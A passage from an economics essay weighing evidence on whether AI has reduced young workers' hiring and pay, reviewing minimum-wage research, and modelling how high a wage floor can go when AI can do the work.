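Employers can use AI in place of people more easily by hiring fewer applicants than by laying off staff. Turning away an applicant requires no severance pay, and the firm doesn't lose anyone who knows its clients. If AI is behind the shortfall in hiring, young applicants have lost bargaining power, since many have no offer to negotiate. Those who do get an offer have fewer alternatives, which should lower their starting pay.

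Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's summary of the revised study, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), reports that young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on knowledge picked up through practice and mentoring. This may help explain why experience protects workers. It also fits the earlier point that knowledge protects an employee less once the firm has a usable record of it.

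The damage is worst in computing. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) reported that new graduates in computer science and related fields faced a job market as hard as in a major recession.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a second report on missing jobs, by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the non-profit RAISE US. The report covers white-collar workers of all ages. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million (4.5 per cent) fewer than it would have if employment had kept growing as it did between 2005 and 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Here too, the shortfall comes mostly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

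The 1.5 million figure assumes that a fifteen-year trend would have continued. The fall of 700,000 does not depend on that assumption, but it is measured from a point soon after a hiring boom. The report also found that, in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021. The share barely changed in the economy as a whole. The fall in those industries is modest. If entry-level jobs normally make up 20 per cent of postings, it would reduce their share to between 18.4 and 19.4 per cent.

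RAISE US also has a stake in the subject. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reported that RAISE US began with more than $500 million to spend on retraining and similar programmes, and that its main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

Moder and Pommer (2026), two ECB economists, reached a similar result for American jobs using public statistics. In *AI and the US labour market*, they sorted occupations by the risk that AI will replace workers instead of helping them. A computer programmer and a computer science teacher are equally exposed to AI, for example, but the programmer is at higher risk because AI complements more of what the teacher does. Between 2019 and 2025, employment fell by more than 4 per cent in high-risk occupations, such as graphic design, and rose by 13 per cent in low-risk ones, such as electrical work. After accounting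 for changes in each industry, employment grew by about 15 percentage points less in high-risk occupations than in low-risk ones.

Generative AI can't be responsible for all 15 points, because that estimate counts from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and the gap had already opened by 2022, though it widened faster afterward. The measure of risk also covers older technology such as image recognition and automated translation.

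### Could something else explain the fall in hiring?

Higher interest rates are an alternative explanation. Firms pay to train beginners before they see a return, so they may hire fewer of them when borrowing is expensive. Irwin and Brown note that the Burning Glass and RAISE US researchers themselves mention interest rates as a possible cause. But in the ADP data, the gap among young workers remains after Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and it kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates peaked.

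Firms also hired heavily during the pandemic and may have been returning to normal, but this probably doesn't explain the fall in young workers' jobs in the ADP data. Exposed occupations had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other occupations by November 2022, and young workers' jobs in them kept falling. The gap also remains when technology firms and computer occupations, where over-hiring was most notorious, are excluded. Over-hiring is harder to rule out as a cause of the 700,000 white-collar job losses since April 2023, because that figure covers all ages and makes no comparison by exposure to AI.

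Comparing exposed and unexposed jobs inside the same firm at the same time would best guard against both explanations, since a firm that had over-hired or could not borrow would presumably cut back on both kinds of job. Earlier versions of the study led with such an estimate, a 13 per cent relative decline as of July 2025. The 2026 revision leads instead with the simpler 19 per cent gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the within-firm estimates still point the same way but became more sensitive to modelling choices after improvements to the data.

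Remote work is harder to rule out. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, whom Moder and Pommer cite, question whether AI is replacing junior workers, because the occupations most exposed to it are largely those that moved to working from home after the pandemic. Firms may be reluctant to hire beginners who won't have colleagues working beside them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after accounting for remote work. The gap shrinks when they account for education, which they say could mean either that something other than AI has hurt graduates or that AI hurts them because it is good at what universities teach.

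The most persuasive evidence that AI contributed to the decline is that young workers lost jobs in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment held steady or rose where people use it for assistance. Interest rates and remote work don't obviously explain that pattern. The measure of how people use AI comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, which records what people ask the AI model Claude to do. The main version of the measure dates from March 2025, more than two years into the decline, so cause and effect could partly run the other way, with teams that have lost junior workers giving those workers' tasks to Claude.

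Other data are less clear. The ADP gap is larger than the one in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the difference is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, and that part of it reflects recent revisions to the weights in a Census Bureau survey. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) summarises two studies with conflicting results. Johnston and Makridis, with data up to 2024, found that employment grew in sectors more exposed to AI. Tucker found that firms in exposed industries hired fewer young people immediately after ChatGPT appeared, although part of that trend may have begun earlier. Moder and Pommer also cite Massenkoff and McCrory, who found no significant rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations. But official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so this measure would miss graduates who have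 never had one.

AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people into some exposed jobs, but how much of the 19 per cent it explains is unknown. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their results are descriptive and do not estimate a causal effect.

### What has happened to pay?

If employers were already using AI to bargain harder, the workers they kept should be earning less than they otherwise would. In the ADP data, firms have adjusted employment rather than base pay. But base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which are easier to cut than salaries. Employers can also let inflation erode pay by giving smaller raises, an effect that takes years to add up.

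Moder and Pommer found no significant difference in wage growth between high-risk and low-risk occupations since 2019. They used each occupation's median hourly wage, which depends on who works in the occupation as well as what each person earns. For example, a department with 20 juniors on $20 an hour and 80 seniors on $40 has an average wage of $36. If the firm stops replacing juniors until only ten remain, and everyone's real pay falls by 3 per cent, the average rises to $36.64. Medians can be distorted in the same way when the missing workers are low-paid. Because so many young workers are missing from exposed jobs, pay could have fallen for the people still in them even if the occupation's median is stable.

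Data on individuals avoid this problem. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of earnings and hours. They compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with workers whose employers did not. By 2024 chatbots had made no detectable difference to earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent.

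Workers in the survey said chatbots saved them about 3 per cent of their time, and only a small fraction of that gain reached their pay. This could be because workers had little bargaining power, because employers hadn't noticed the time saved, or because workers spent it on something other than extra output. The comparison also tests only the effect of using AI, so it would miss a general loss of bargaining power caused by the threat of it. Workers whose employers have no interest in chatbots this year may still worry about next year, so such a loss would affect both groups and cancel out.

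*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, does report a large fall in pay. It compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and used the Anthropic index to identify those where people use AI most. In these occupations, it reports a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth after 2023 and no detectable change in employment. Edlich and Slok suggest that firms are taking the gains from AI through lower pay instead of fewer staff, which is close to what we would expect if the threat of automation were holding down pay.

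Edlich and Slok's main result is ambiguously worded, but they appear to mean that pay ended up 6.7 per cent lower than it would have been. They put the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, which is about $4,800 each, or 6.7 per cent of a $72,000 salary. A 6.7 per cent decline in wage *growth* would only reduce a raise of 2 per cent to 1.87 per cent.

There are reasons to doubt a loss of that size. The estimated effect is largest for service workers, at 24.3 per cent, and absent among top earners. If exposed service workers had lost a quarter of their pay relative to others in about two years, many would have left for jobs not exposed to AI, and employment in their occupations should have fallen. The pandemic may also have affected the estimate. Employers of low-paid workers raised wages sharply when jobs were plentiful, and if restaurants and warehouses raised them more than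 call centres did, call centre pay would have fallen behind for reasons unrelated to AI. The study also does not measure output, so it cannot show that firms kept gains that workers had produced.

| Study | Country and period | Jobs in exposed occupations | Pay in exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US, 2021 to June 2026 | 19% shortfall at ages 22–25, no comparable gap for experienced workers | Little adjustment in base pay |
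| Moder and Pommer | US, 2019–2025 | Grew about 15 points less | No significant effect |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Denmark, to 2024 | No effect on hours | No effect above 1% |
| Edlich and Slok | US, 2015–2025 | No detectable effect | 6.7% lower |

Moder and Pommer found an effect on jobs and none on pay, while Edlich and Slok found the reverse for the same country and nearly the same years. One paper classifies occupations by the risk of replacement and the other by how much people use Claude, and either result might change if the paper used the other's measure. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, whose study of quits is described earlier, also found lower pay for work exposed to AI, especially at large firms. The evidence on pay is therefore mixed, and the better data on individual workers end in 2024, when AI could do much less than it can now.

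Even a solid finding that pay fell while employment held up could have an explanation other than weaker bargaining power. David Autor and Neil Thompson argue in *Expertise* (2025) that the effect of automation on pay depends on which tasks it removes. Automating the simple parts of a job leaves work that requires more expertise, so pay rises and fewer people qualify. If the difficult parts are automated, more people can do the job and pay falls. They found both patterns in four decades of American data from before generative AI.

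If AI now handles the difficult parts of a bookkeeper's work, the bookkeeper's pay may fall because many more applicants could do what is left, even at a firm whose manager would never consider running the accounts without a person. Employment data can help distinguish the explanations. Employment should rise if a job now needs less expertise, fall if demand for the work has dropped, and stay about the same if employers have only gained a stronger threat to replace workers with AI. But a mixture of lower demand and lower expertise could also leave employment about the same, so the pattern that Edlich and Slok report would not show which explanation is right, even if their numbers were correct.

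### Is there direct evidence of the threat?

Freelancers should feel a loss of bargaining power early, because they agree a new price for each job and have no salary that custom protects from cuts. Moder and Pommer cite a study by Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou of a large online platform, which found that freelancers in the occupations most affected by generative AI lost both work and earnings. But earnings depend on the number of jobs as well as the price of each, so they can fall even if no client has negotiated a lower price. The loss of both work and earnings looks more like the result of clients using AI in place of freelancers than of clients using the threat of AI to push prices down.

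Only 15 per cent of European firms using AI named lower labour costs as a factor, according to ECB economists quoted in eNCA's *AI not hitting European jobs for now*. Those that invested in AI to cut jobs did cut them. The low share suggests that few European managers intended to replace workers, which would make explicit threats to do so uncommon in pay talks. But a firm that adopts AI for other reasons can still benefit from the threat. Staff who have read that Amazon and Allianz cited AI when cutting jobs may ask for less, even if no one mentions replacement.

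If fear of AI were holding workers back, they would quit less and accept smaller raises, even at firms with no plans for AI. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín found that people in exposed occupations moved directly to new jobs less often than before, but a shortage of vacancies would have the same effect. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to ask workers what they expect AI to do to their jobs, then check whether those who expect the worst ask for less than colleagues with the same prospects elsewhere. Caldwell, Haegele and Heining's survey of how German firms bargain shows that employers will answer detailed questions about pay talks, so a similar survey could ask whether AI comes up in them.

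### Is policy to blame instead of technology?

The Economic Policy Institute regards the debate as a distraction. In March 2024 its economists Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer argued that technology, including AI, had little to do with decades of slow wage growth. They blamed institutional changes, including the decline of unions and the erosion of the federal minimum wage, that gave employers too much power over typical workers.

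The timing supports them about the past, since American wage growth slowed long before chatbots became available. Mengano's finding that professionals and managers lost more bargaining power than routine workers, whose jobs were easier to automate, also supports them. Institutions matter too in an ECB analysis of AI and inflation, because when a technology lets the same number of workers produce more, how much their income rises depends on their bargaining power. According to the analysis, if AI instead makes capital more productive, the gains go to the owners of capital.

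"Little to do with" understates the role of technology in general. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute about half of the rise in American wage inequality between groups since 1980 to automation. Even if the true share were half their estimate, automation would still account for about a quarter of the rise. The better reply is that AI could worsen today's imbalance even if policy caused it.

Suppose a change in the law raised the bargaining weight of the worker on $25 an hour from 0.4 to 0.6. Without AI, the wage would rise to $30. With AI available at $30 an hour, the Nash formula gives $24, which is $3 more than the worker would get without the new law but less than the original $25.

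If Bivens and Zipperer are right, workers exposed to AI should keep their pay where labour institutions are strong. Denmark, where unions negotiate most pay, fits that prediction so far, but chatbots were saving Danish workers only 3 per cent of their time. Arnoud found larger pay losses where American unions were stronger, which is evidence against the prediction.

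## What happens to jobs when a minimum wage rises?

Bivens and Zipperer count the erosion of the federal minimum wage among the causes of slow American wage growth. The usual objection to raising it is that employers would hire fewer people. This is correct where employers take the wage as given, but a firm with monopsony power may hire more people instead.

Without AI or a wage floor, the firm in the running example employs 100 people at $20 an hour. One more worker would add $29.90, but the firm doesn't hire because it would have to give the other 100 a raise too. If the law sets a floor of $25, the firm must pay everyone $25 whether or not it hires the extra worker, so that worker costs only $25 and is worth hiring. The firm keeps hiring until it has 150 workers, because the last one adds exactly $25 and nobody else is willing to work for that wage.

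If the wage floor is higher still, more people want jobs than the firm will hire. At $28, 180 people would work there, but the firm hires only 120, because the 120th worker adds $28 in value and the next would add less.

| Wage floor | People willing to work | Workers employed | Revenue added by the last worker | Revenue left after wages, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (wage is $20) | 100 | 100 | $30 | $1,500 |
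| $23 | 130 | 130 | $27 | $1,365 |
| $25 | 150 | 150 | $25 | $1,125 |
| $28 | 180 | 120 | $28 | $720 |
| $30 | 200 | 100 | $30 | $500 |
| $32 | 220 | 80 | $32 | $320 |

Employment falls back to 100 when the floor reaches $30, the hundredth worker's marginal revenue product before there was a floor. A floor can therefore raise both pay and employment above their original levels only within the gap that monopsony creates between the wage and marginal revenue product. If ε is 2, pay can rise by half before employment falls below its original level. If ε is 4, so that workers earn 80 cents per dollar of marginal revenue product, pay can rise by a quarter. If employers took the wage as given, the market would already pay $25 and employ 150 people, and a $30 floor would eliminate 50 jobs.

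The firm also has to cover its other costs. If it spends $600 an hour on premises and equipment, it will eventually close under a $30 floor, even though every worker adds at least $30.

Employment alone doesn't show how workers fare. With a $30 floor, the firm employs as many people as it did without a floor, and each earns $10 more an hour. If the jobs go to the 100 people with the worst alternatives, total worker rent rises from $500 to $1,500 an hour. If the firm chooses at random among the 200 who want a job, total rent is only $1,000, and workers as a group would do better with a $25 floor, which gives them $1,125.

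A wage floor creates jobs in this way only at firms that post one wage for everyone. In the earlier bargaining example, a worker who added $30 an hour settled for $23. A $28 floor would shift another $5 an hour from the employer to that worker, but the employer would have no new reason to hire anyone else.

### Counting jobs around a new minimum

In April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania left its own unchanged. David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed about 400 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after the change. The average New Jersey restaurant gained about half a full-time job, while the average Pennsylvania restaurant lost about two. Most of the difference came from Pennsylvania's losses, and a comparison of two states cannot rule out a local cause for them. David Neumark and William Wascher later used restaurants'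 payroll records and found that employment had fallen in New Jersey relative to Pennsylvania. Card and Krueger replied with official data that showed little change in employment.

*The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs* (Cengiz, Dube and colleagues, 2019) studied 138 increases in state minimum wages between 1979 and 2016. It counted the jobs in each one-dollar pay band from three years before an increase to five years after it, and compared the changes with those in other states. If employers raise pay and keep their staff, the jobs that disappear below the new minimum should reappear at or just above it, whereas fewer will reappear if employers cut jobs.

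In the study, the number of jobs paying less than the new minimum fell by 1.8 per cent of total employment, and the number paying up to $4 above it rose by 2.1 per cent of total employment. Affected workers' pay rose by 6.8 per cent, and their employment did not change detectably. Economists summarise such results with the own-wage elasticity, the percentage change in employment for each 1 per cent rise in pay. A value of −0.5 means a 10 per cent raise reduces employment by 5 per cent. The study's estimate was positive but imprecise, and it ruled out values below −0.45.

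Jobs exposed to outside competition did less well. Manufacturers may lose customers to rivals that do not face the higher minimum, whereas a restaurant's nearest competitors usually have to pay it too. The own-wage elasticity in manufacturing was about −1.4, though this estimate was also imprecise.

About 40 per cent of the overall wage gain came from spillovers, meaning raises beyond what the law required. These raises reached workers earning up to $3 above the new minimum. Only people who already had jobs received them, which suggests that employers were preserving pay differences among their staff. If the minimum had raised pay by improving workers' outside options, new hires should have gained too.

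### The case that minimum wages reduce jobs

Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, reworked one version of the study by Cengiz and colleagues, using the same 138 increases, and found significant job losses. Their main objection is that the original divided employment by each state's current population. If people leave a state after it raises its minimum wage, jobs and population can fall together while the ratio stays the same. When they held population fixed and counted jobs at every level of pay, total employment fell by 0.6 per cent over the five years after an increase. It fell by 1.3 per cent when they gave small states as much weight as large ones.

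Holding the population fixed can also bias the estimate. If people leave expensive states because of housing costs, for example, jobs that would have gone anyway will be counted as losses caused by the minimum wage.

The estimated losses also seem large for the number of workers involved. Only 8.6 per cent of workers earned less than the new minimum before a typical increase. If they bore the whole loss, a raise of about 7 per cent put between 7 and 15 per cent of them out of work. In the estimate that gives every state equal weight, nearly two-thirds of the loss was in jobs paying at least $5 above the minimum. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez argue that minimum wages drive some firms out of business, which would eliminate better-paid jobs too. But Cengiz and colleagues calculate that minimum-wage workers account for only about 2 per cent of production, so any effect on better-paid jobs should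 be very small. They treat a large change in those jobs as a sign that something else is affecting the results.

The restaurant results are harder to dismiss because employment fell by between 0.9 and 2 per cent in every version, including those that divided by current population. The own-wage elasticities ranged from about −0.6 to −1.4. At −0.6, restaurant workers as a group still earn more after the increase, but at −1.4 they earn less because the job losses outweigh the raises. A 2024 review by Arindrajit Dube and Attila Lindner had put the figure at −0.03, using a similar method. The losses in the new study grew over time, which fits slow responses such as closures and automation.

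Other evidence also suggests job losses. In 2022 Neumark and Peter Shirley reviewed American studies published since 1992 and asked most of the researchers which estimates best represented their findings. Nearly 80 per cent of those estimates were negative. The evidence was strongest for teenagers, less-educated workers and people whose pay the minimum directly affected, and weaker for low-wage industries. In Japan, *Just After Minimum Wage Hikes* (2025) found an own-wage elasticity of −0.54 within six months of increases that averaged 4.7 per cent in 2023.

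Neumark and Shirley's count of negative estimates does not show how large the job losses are. Dube and Ben Zipperer collected own-wage elasticities from 72 studies and found a median of −0.13, which means that a 10 per cent rise in affected workers' wages eliminates 1.3 per cent of their jobs. This median is compatible with the count, because most studies could find losses that are real but small, so the two reviews differ more in emphasis than in facts.

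### Is monopsony the reason that losses are small?

Job losses after a minimum wage rise may be small because employers have monopsony power or because customers accept higher prices. José Azar and co-authors tested the monopsony explanation by comparing retail jobs in local markets across the United States. Where many employers competed for workers, a higher minimum wage reduced employment. The losses were smaller in more concentrated markets, and employment rose in the most concentrated ones.

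The running example predicts this pattern, since a $30 floor eliminates a third of the jobs where employers take the wage as given and none at the monopsonist. The pattern might also explain why so many studies find an average effect near zero, if job gains in some places offset losses in others. Concentration is only a rough measure of employers' power over pay, but that should make the pattern harder to find. A more serious concern is that concentrated markets, which are often small towns, may differ in some other way that affects how they respond to a higher minimum wage.

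Quits provide another test, because a firm with monopsony power should keep more of its staff when it raises pay. Wiltshire, McPherson and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Wage Effects and Monopsony Explanations*, followed fast-food restaurants as minimum wages rose to $15 over seven years. Pay rose substantially, fewer workers left and employment did not fall. Employment even rose in the tight labour market after the pandemic, when workers responded more to pay. That makes sense if a firm is short of staff, because the same raise then attracts more people.

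Workers may also move to better-paying firms. When Germany introduced a national minimum wage of €8.50 in 2015, about 15 per cent of employees were earning less. Christian Dustmann and co-authors found that these workers' pay rose and employment did not fall. Some low-paid workers moved to larger, more productive establishments that paid more, and these moves accounted for up to 17 per cent of the wage gain. When a small firm closes or shrinks, a job loss can therefore appear in one set of records even though its former staff are earning more elsewhere.

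### Fewer hours and more selective hiring

Employers can respond to a minimum wage by cutting hours or choosing more productive workers, without reducing the number of people they employ. Ordinary surveys may miss both responses. In *Price Floors and Employer Preferences*, Horton (2017) measured them through an experiment on an online marketplace where employers hire people for tasks such as data entry and programming. The platform randomly assigned 159,656 job openings to have no minimum wage or a minimum of $2, $3 or $4 an hour. Applicants who bid below the minimum had to raise their bids. Neither employers nor applicants knew about the experiment.

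The $4 minimum reduced the share of openings in which anyone was hired from 35 to 33 per cent, a fall of about 7 per cent. Among jobs likely to pay little, the fall was about 10 per cent. When employers did hire someone for those jobs, the $3 and $4 minimums each reduced hours worked by over 25 per cent.

Employers who had to pay more hired more productive workers. Under the $4 minimum, the people hired for low-paid jobs had previously earned about 15 per cent more per hour than those hired without a minimum. More productive workers finish a task sooner, and Horton estimates that this explains about half of the fall in hours. The rest may be because employers asked for less work.

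The platform later applied a minimum to everyone. Workers who had been charging less than the new minimum became less likely to get hired. Horton (2025), the version published in the *American Economic Review*, also found that employers posted far fewer low-paid jobs.

This seems to conflict with Cengiz and colleagues, who found no sign that employers replaced less-educated or younger workers with others. But on the online platform, the mix of workers' countries also changed little except under the highest minimum. Employers mostly replaced workers with others who would have looked similar in a survey. A minimum wage could therefore leave total employment unchanged while shutting out the least productive workers.

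How often this happens in ordinary jobs is unclear. An online employer can compare the ratings and past earnings of applicants from around the world, while a restaurant manager may have three local applicants and little information about them. Most employers in the experiment also hired only one person, so they had no other staff whose pay would rise with a new hire's. The main reason a wage floor creates jobs at a monopsonist was therefore absent, so the experiment is a poor test of the prediction that it does.

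*Minimum-Wage Increases and Low-Wage Employment*, by Jardim, Long and colleagues, found a similar split between jobs and hours in Seattle, where the minimum wage rose to as much as $11 in 2015 and $13 in 2016. Low-paid workers there were as likely to stay employed as similar workers elsewhere in Washington State, but they worked fewer hours, especially if they had little experience. Businesses also hired fewer newcomers into low-paid jobs. A higher minimum may therefore benefit people who already have jobs but hurt those looking for their first one.

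### California's $20 fast-food wage

In April 2024 California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour. The increase covered more than 500,000 workers (Rogelberg, 2026, *Economists warned California not to raise the minimum wage to $20*). The minimum rose by 25 per cent, but average pay rose much less because pay at some chains and in some cities was already above $16. The burger chain In-N-Out, for example, was offering new staff $17.50 in 2023.

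Researchers disagree about how California's fast-food minimum wage affected jobs. In July 2025, Clemens, Edwards and Meer first estimated in *Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment?* that fast-food employment had fallen by 2.7 per cent relative to the rest of the country, or 3.2 per cent after adjusting for earlier trends. Their revised paper, *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage*, uses two official datasets. After one year, the typical loss is 3 per cent in one dataset and 1.5 per cent in the other. After two years, it is about 3.5 per cent in both.

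In earlier work with Denis Sosinskiy, Michael Reich, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, found no job losses. According to Rogelberg, Reich's April 2026 paper reached the same conclusion using payroll data, job postings and phone-location records. It also found that average weekly pay had risen 11 per cent.

*Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (Dube, 2026) used the same official datasets as the revised paper by Clemens and colleagues but found smaller effects. Pay rose by about 7 per cent. A standard comparison with other states gave an own-wage elasticity of −0.19, which implies a job loss of 1.3 per cent. When Dube gave more weight to states whose fast-food employment had followed California's before the law, the estimate shrank to −0.04, or a loss of 0.3 per cent. Across 32 versions of the analysis, the results ranged from a loss of about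 2 per cent to a gain of about 1.8 per cent.

The disagreement is mainly about what would have happened without the law. California's labour market was already on a different path from other states', so an estimated effect of only a few per cent depends heavily on the choice of comparison. The two-year estimate could also be distorted by federal immigration raids. Rogelberg cites a University of California, Merced, study which found that private-sector employment in the state fell by 3.1 per cent after the raids increased. In a comparison with other states, some of that loss could be wrongly attributed to the minimum wage, though the raids could not explain a loss in the first year.

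Neither side's estimates suggest that the law left fast-food workers worse off as a group. If pay rose by 7 per cent and employment fell by 3.5 per cent, their total pay still rose by about 3 per cent, though those who lost jobs or were never hired did not share in the gain.

Far fewer people left their jobs after the increase. Dube estimates that each one per cent rise in pay reduced the departure rate by 1.7 to 4.2 per cent. If recruitment responded as strongly, ε would be between 3.4 and 8.4, and workers would have earned 77 to 89 cents per dollar of marginal revenue product. At those values, pay could rise by 12 to 29 per cent before employment fell below its starting point. The average raise was smaller, but a restaurant that had paid everyone $16 had to raise pay by 25 per cent. The law could easily have created jobs at some restaurants and eliminated them at others.

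These values of ε are probably too low for a single restaurant. The law raised pay at all the large chains together, so a worker who left one could earn the higher wage at another. If only one chain had raised its pay, departures from it would probably have fallen more.

### Who pays for the raise?

Zipperer (2022) argues in *Turnover, Prices, and Reallocation* that low-wage labour markets adjust to a higher minimum wage through lower turnover, higher prices and workers moving to better-paying employers. Reich's figures for California show how this might work. Labour makes up about 30 per cent of a restaurant's operating costs, so an 11 per cent pay rise increases total costs by about 3 per cent. Prices rose by 1.5 per cent, or about six cents on a $4 item, which covered roughly half of the added cost.

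Lower turnover could cover some of the rest, because replacing a fast-food worker costs a restaurant $5,864 on average, according to the Cornell data that Rogelberg cites. Profits may have covered some too. The California Governor's Office (2026), which has an interest in defending the law, quotes the Berkeley research as finding that monopsony profits "absorbed a substantial share of the cost increase."

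Other data show a larger effect on prices. *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that the price of eating out rose by 3.3 to 3.6 per cent in four California metropolitan areas, compared with 17 areas elsewhere. This is more than the law's direct costs can easily explain. Even if fast-food restaurants had passed on the whole cost of a 7 to 11 per cent pay rise, their prices would have risen by only 2 to 3 per cent, and the price index also includes restaurants that the law does not cover. Clemens and colleagues suggest that the effects spread to full-service restaurants. But Dube found only limited effects on pay at employers outside the law, so those restaurants would have had to raise prices for some other reason, such as weaker competition from fast food.

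The best evidence on who pays for a higher minimum wage comes from Hungary, which nearly doubled its minimum wage between 2000 and 2002. Péter Harasztosi and Attila Lindner estimated from firms' accounts that consumers paid about 75 per cent of the cost through higher prices and owners paid the rest through lower profits. Job losses were small overall, but larger in industries where firms could not easily raise prices.

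Higher prices don't fit easily with the simplest monopsony explanation. In the running example, a $25 floor makes the firm hire more people and produce more, so it would have to lower its prices to sell the extra output. Prices rose instead in Hungary, California and Card and Krueger's study of New Jersey. Monopsony can still be part of the explanation. Wiltshire and colleagues found that wages rose faster than prices at McDonald's restaurants, which they take as a sign that the owners had been earning monopsony profits and gave some of them up. But in most places consumers, including workers who eat at the same restaurants, seem to have paid for part of the raise.

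### How high have minimum wages gone?

A $15 minimum is higher relative to local wages in rural Mississippi than in San Francisco, so researchers usually compare a minimum with the median wage in the same area. Cengiz and colleagues found no sign that job losses grew as this ratio rose, up to about 59 per cent. Germany's minimum began at about half the national median.

*Are Minimum Wage Effects Greater in Low-Wage Areas?* (Godøy and Reich, 2020) found higher wages and no detectable loss of employment or hours in American counties where low local pay pushed the minimum wage as high as 82 per cent of the median. California's fast-food minimum is about 77 per cent of the state's median hourly wage, but it covers only one industry. Workers who can't get a job at a chain can look for one elsewhere at the lower general minimum, an option they would lose if the same floor applied to every employer.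 The evidence is fairly good for minimums up to about 60 per cent of the median and much more limited above that.

### One minimum for many different firms

In a model of the American economy, David Berger, Kyle Herkenhoff and Simon Mongey found that even a well-chosen minimum wage undoes very little of the harm that monopsony does by holding down pay and employment. Firms in the model differ in productivity and in their power over pay, and workers can move between them.

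A floor that suits one firm can be far too high for another. Suppose a second firm faces the same labour supply curve as the firm in the running example, but its work is less valuable, so its marginal revenue product is 25 − 0.1L instead of 40 − 0.1L. Without a floor, it employs 50 people at $15 an hour. A floor of $17.50 would maximise its employment, at 75 people, but would have no effect at the original firm, which already pays $20. A $25 floor would maximise employment at the original firm, but the second firm would shut down because no worker there adds more than $25.

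Monopsony costs the two firms and their workers a combined $312.50 an hour in lost output, after subtracting the lowest pay the missing workers would accept. The $17.50 floor recovers a fifth of this, $62.50, and no other single floor does better. The $25 floor recovers $250 at the stronger firm but destroys $500 an hour in profit and worker rent at the weaker one. That loss would be smaller if some of the 50 people who lose their jobs found better ones, as some low-paid workers did in Germany.

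Berger, Herkenhoff and Mongey include such moves in their model and still find only small gains. The minimum wage that does most to correct the inefficiency from monopsony is below $8 an hour, and the gain is worth less than 0.2 per cent of lifetime consumption. When they also value shifting income to poorer people, the best minimum rises to about $11. At that level, all of the gain comes from redistribution, and efficiency is slightly lower than with no minimum.

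These figures depend on the model and on how much weight it gives to poorer people, so they are a weak basis for choosing a particular minimum. The reasoning behind them is more reliable, because firms that hire similar workers differ greatly in productivity. It also makes redistribution the main purpose of a minimum wage, since most of the benefit comes from moving money from owners and customers to low-paid workers. That can be worthwhile even if a minimum creates no jobs.

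## How high can a wage floor go when AI can do the work?

A wage floor can raise pay without reducing employment only while people remain cheaper than AI. In the running example, AI does a worker's job at an effective cost, c, of $22 an hour. Without a floor, the firm employs 60 people at $16 an hour and uses AI for the work of another 120. It doesn't hire a 61st person because it would have to raise everyone else's pay too, making the hire slightly more expensive than AI.

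A floor of $20 removes this reason not to hire. The firm must pay everyone $20 regardless of how many people it hires, so each new worker adds only $20 to its costs, $2 less than AI. It hires all 100 people willing to work at that wage and cuts its use of AI from 120 worker-equivalents to 80. Pay and employment return to where they were before the firm had AI. Workers gain $320 an hour in rent while the firm loses only $160, because 40 people willing to work for between $16 and $20 take over work that AI was doing for $22.

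| Effective AI cost | Wage floor | Hourly wage | Workers employed | AI, in worker-equivalents | Total worker rent, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $22 | None | $16 | 60 | 120 | $180 |
| $22 | $20 | $20 | 100 | 80 | $500 |
| $22 | Just below $22 | Almost $22 | Almost 120 | Just over 60 | Almost $720 |
| $22 | Above $22 | None paid | 0 | 180 | $0 |
| $15 | None | $12.50 | 25 | 225 | $31 |
| $15 | Just below $15 | Almost $15 | Almost 50 | Just over 200 | Almost $125 |
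| $15 | $20 | None paid | 0 | 250 | $0 |

Raising the floor further adds jobs until the floor reaches $22, where the firm employs almost 120 people. Above $22 it employs nobody, because AI is cheaper than every worker. Before the firm had AI, it employed 120 workers at a floor of $28 and 100 at a floor of $30.

If AI gets cheaper, the highest workable floor falls too. If AI costs $15 and there is no floor, the firm pays $12.50 and employs 25 people. A floor just below $15 raises employment to almost 50. But the $20 floor that protected 100 jobs when AI cost $22 now eliminates all of them.

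AI that costs $22 an hour has reduced what the last worker adds from $30 an hour to $22. The firm has monopsony power, so it pays $6 less than that, or $16. A wage floor can recover this $6 markdown by raising pay to $22, but it can't recover the $8 lost to AI, because the firm can buy the same work from a software supplier for $22.

The same limit applies where workers bargain individually. In the earlier bargaining example, where AI cost $20, the Nash formula gave a wage of $17, so a floor could add up to $3 before the employer automated the job. Under the outside option principle, the wage was already $20, and the employer would automate the job under any higher floor. How much a floor can restore therefore depends on how close the wage already was to c.

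### When AI does some work better than other work

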